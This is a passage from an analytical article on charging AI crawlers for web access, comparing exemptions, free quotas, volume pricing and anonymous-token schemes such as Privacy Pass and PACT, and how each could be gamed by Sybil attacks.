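A site that charges also risks losing readers, because an AI service that doesn't pay for a page may stop linking to it. Figures for bykamo's site and SEOmator's crawl-to-refer ratios allow a rough estimate of this loss. The site earned five cents from 5,811 crawler requests, or 0.00086 cents per request. OpenAI's crawlers fetched 782 pages for each visit they sent in October. If a visit earns half a cent from advertising, the site loses 0.00064 cents for each OpenAI request it turns away, slightly less than it gains per request by charging.

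Google fetched 3.8 pages for each visit it sent, so turning away one of its requests would lose the site 0.13 cents, about 150 times what the site would gain. That supports bykamo's decision to let ordinary search engines in free. The result also depends on what the site does. For a shop that makes 20 cents per visit, losing OpenAI's links would cost about 30 times what the charge brought in. A health charity may earn nothing from visits and still want its advice to appear in AI answers.

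These estimates combine one small site's payments with averages for Cloudflare's whole network, and they undercount visits from ChatGPT. Some site owners are evidently worried about disappearing from AI systems, though, since Common Crawl now publishes a free guide to checking whether those systems can reach a site.

### Would free access be better?

Creative Commons cautiously supports charging, because it thinks some sites would otherwise put their pages behind stricter paywalls or take them down. It proposes seven principles, including that hosting companies and content networks shouldn't switch charging on for their customers, that sites should be able to slow heavy crawlers down without blocking them, and that payment systems should preserve access for researchers, archives and accessibility tools. Creative Commons (2025) has worked with the group behind Really Simple Licensing, a standard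 for posting terms such as a price per crawl, though it calls itself and such systems "strange bedfellows".

Downes, a writer on open education, thinks the risks Creative Commons lists are reason enough to oppose these systems, and that its principles have no chance of protecting an open web. The principles are voluntary, so a site that wants to charge archives can ignore them. But the load from crawlers makes it hard for sites to remain free, which weakens this criticism. Scrapers at kernel.org occupy 14 processor cores, and when crawlers knock a site offline, researchers lose access too.

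Publishers similarly argue that they will gradually lose the income they need to produce articles if AI companies take their work without paying and send few readers back. According to Rijo, direct deals with AI companies go mostly to the largest publishers, so a small one may have to choose between charging, blocking and giving its work away. This is a good argument for charging AI companies but a poor one for charging a university group, which doesn't compete with the publisher for readers.

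Companies that sell payment systems have their own interests. Cloudflare doesn't publish its share of pay per crawl payments, so site owners can't tell in advance how much of the price they will receive. Creative Commons worries that such companies could gain the power to decide how people experience the web. Cloudflare argues that finer controls would help honest users, because currently the best response to an attack from an AI platform is often to block everyone on it. That is plausible, but Cloudflare would also be well placed to run those controls.

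Creative Commons' principles for pay-to-crawl systems are hard to satisfy together. Under them, systems should treat researchers and companies differently but also collect as little data as possible, and a site can't give researchers a lower price without some evidence that they are researchers. An earlier Creative Commons briefing, *Pay-To-Crawl* (2025), lists authentication as the first component of these systems because they require whoever runs a crawler to identify themselves.

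### Exemptions

Exemptions work best for a few well-known visitors. The Internet Archive and Common Crawl could sign their requests with Web Bot Auth, and any site that recognised their keys could let them in free. For assistants fetching a single page, squirrelscan advises exempting ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User.

If the site checks only the name, a scraper can claim the exemption too. If it also checks where the request came from, the exemption helps only the customers of three large companies. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses a published range of addresses, obtained 77 per cent of the pages that sites had refused to an unverified program calling itself Claude-User. A student's home-made assistant has no published range. It would often do better by claiming to be Chrome, which removed 61 per cent of the refusals that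 the same program received under AI names.

Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials for vetted bots, which would let a site exempt a whole category, such as nonprofits, without learning which member is visiting. The narrower the category, the less the credential hides, because a credential that only a few operators qualify for nearly identifies its holder. A small site also can't realistically vet bots itself, since few operators would bother to register with it.

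### Free quotas and rising prices

A free quota would help light users, and nobody would have to decide who deserves it. Bandara and colleagues propose free but limited access for anonymous personal agents, while training crawlers would negotiate licences. Their tiers depend partly on what an agent declares about itself, so a training crawler could pretend to be thousands of personal agents.

In the earlier notation, a visitor gets *L* free pages per identity, a new identity costs *i*, and the usual price is *c* per page. The quota is safe from a Sybil attack only if a new identity costs at least as much as the pages it brings:

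*i* ≥ *cL*.

Suppose PatronView charges 0.2 cents a page and gives each signed visitor 100 free pages a month. Each identity would then get $2.40 worth of free pages a year. A cheap domain costs about $2, so a scraper would gain little by buying thousands of them. But if 1,000 sites offered the same quota, one $2 domain would get $2,400 worth of pages. To prevent this, the sites would have to share a single limit or make a new identity cost at least $2,400, a price that would shut out the people the quota is for.

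Prices that rise with volume have the same weakness. Suppose a network of sites gives each customer 1,000 free pages a month, then charges 0.1 cents a page up to a million pages and one cent a page after that. A university group that needs a million pages in a month pays $999. An AI company that needs a billion can reduce its bill by posing as many separate customers.

| How the AI company registers | What it pays |
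|---|---|
| As one customer | $9.99 million |
| As 1,000 customers | $999,000 |
| As a million customers | Nothing |

Discounts for large purchases discourage buyers from splitting a purchase, because they would lose the discount. But these discounts make the unfairness worse, since the largest buyers are usually the richest. A flat price per page gives buyers no reason to split or combine purchases, but it is unfair because it can't account for who the buyer is.

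Researchers could still reduce their costs by sharing. If 1,000 university groups split a $10,000 bill for one copy of the same million pages, each would pay $10. Common Crawl already works much like this, except that the pages are free. The site wouldn't have to identify anyone, but a publisher might refuse to sell on those terms because an AI company could join the group.

A site could also limit the total number of pages it serves to unidentified visitors, for example to 100,000 a day. This would protect the server without identity checks, but scrapers could still crowd out honest visitors. If scrapers sent two million requests a day and the site chose at random which to answer, an honest visitor would get about one in 20 of the pages they requested.

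### Anonymous tokens

Anonymous tokens let a site enforce a quota without learning who each visitor is. The standard version is Privacy Pass, which people already use to avoid some CAPTCHAs. An agent picks a long random number and disguises it mathematically. An *issuer* signs the disguised number, and the agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. When the agent uses this token, the site checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used the same number there before. Even if the issuer and the site compare records, they can't tell from the token whose it was.

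The issuer sets the limit by deciding how many tokens to sign. In Cloudflare's example, each user who logs in to an AI platform could get 100 tokens an hour. The platform would know who the user is, but the site wouldn't. If the platform handed out too many tokens, the issuer could stop trusting it.

Basic Privacy Pass tokens have several drawbacks for this purpose. Each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, a site can't cancel an abuser's remaining tokens, and an agent that uses one token at two sites lets them link its visits. Two newer designs address these problems. With Anonymous Rate-limited Credentials, one credential lets an agent make a fixed number of requests at each site, and the sites can't link them. Anonymous Credit Tokens contain a hidden balance, which a site can raise after good behaviour or reduce after bad. Both designs currently require the issuer and the site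 to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. That could reinforce the concentration of power that Creative Commons fears.

Even when visitors' names are hidden, the issuer still has to prevent a Sybil attack, in which one person collects many quotas. Mozilla (2026) argues that a limit must depend on something scarce that honest users already have, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an established account. This would avoid charging newcomers for a new identity. Mozilla objects to Apple's use of the device itself, because people would then have to buy approved hardware and software to access the web.

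Mozilla, Cloudflare and others are designing a system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). A service that already knows the user, such as a VPN company, vouches for them without naming them. A *moderator* then gives the user a credential with a limited balance. Several sites can use the same moderator and share one limit, so nobody would be able to use a single $2 identity to get a separate quota at each of 1,000 sites. An agent could carry its user's credential, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for it.

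The moderator can't see which service vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every newcomer the same starting balance. Mozilla expects the weakest service to determine the size of that balance. If a scraper can buy fake accounts at one trusted service for 5 cents each, and pages are worth 0.2 cents each, the balance shouldn't exceed 25 pages, even for people whose accounts cost $100 a year. Visitors could earn more later by behaving well.

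*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using government identity instead. European Union countries are due to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A person would show the wallet to one issuer, without disclosing a name, and receive *k* tokens for a set period. They could lend the tokens to any program, including a home-made assistant. However, current wallets let a person use several pseudonyms with the issuer and so collect *k* tokens under each one. Limiting each person to *k* tokens would therefore require a change to the wallets.

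People could also rent out their tokens. Suppose each person gets 30 tokens a month, and each token opens a session of 100 pages. A scraper could then copy PatronView with the tokens of 500 people, paying $500 instead of $3,000 if each person accepted $1. It could also spend the same tokens once at every other site that trusted the issuer, since linking its visits across sites wouldn't hurt a scraper. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier system for proving that someone is a person, rented out their keys.

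| Way of easing the price | How one actor could claim many shares | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting named archives or assistants | Use an exempt name | A signature or address that the site can check |
| Exempting a category, such as nonprofits | Set up several nonprofits | An outside body that vets each one |
| Free quota | Create new identities | Something scarce behind each identity |
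| Price that rises with volume | Split purchases among identities | Something scarce behind each identity |
| One limit for all strangers together | Send more requests | Nothing |
| Anonymous tokens | Fake or rent the accounts that earn them | An issuer that limits each person, although this only raises the cost of renting |

Tokens could exclude some of the same people as prices do. Several designs need a zero-knowledge proof. *FibRace* (2025) tested proof generation on more than 1,400 models of phone and other devices, and found that those with less than 3 gigabytes of memory consistently failed. It used a general-purpose proof system. Porcelli cites a more specialised one that takes under a second on a phone, so it may work better on cheap phones.

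Under PACT, people with no trusted service to vouch for them would go back to CAPTCHAs and account forms. The student with the home-made assistant might get in by subscribing to a VPN, but that would cost several dollars a month and save only a few cents on recipes.
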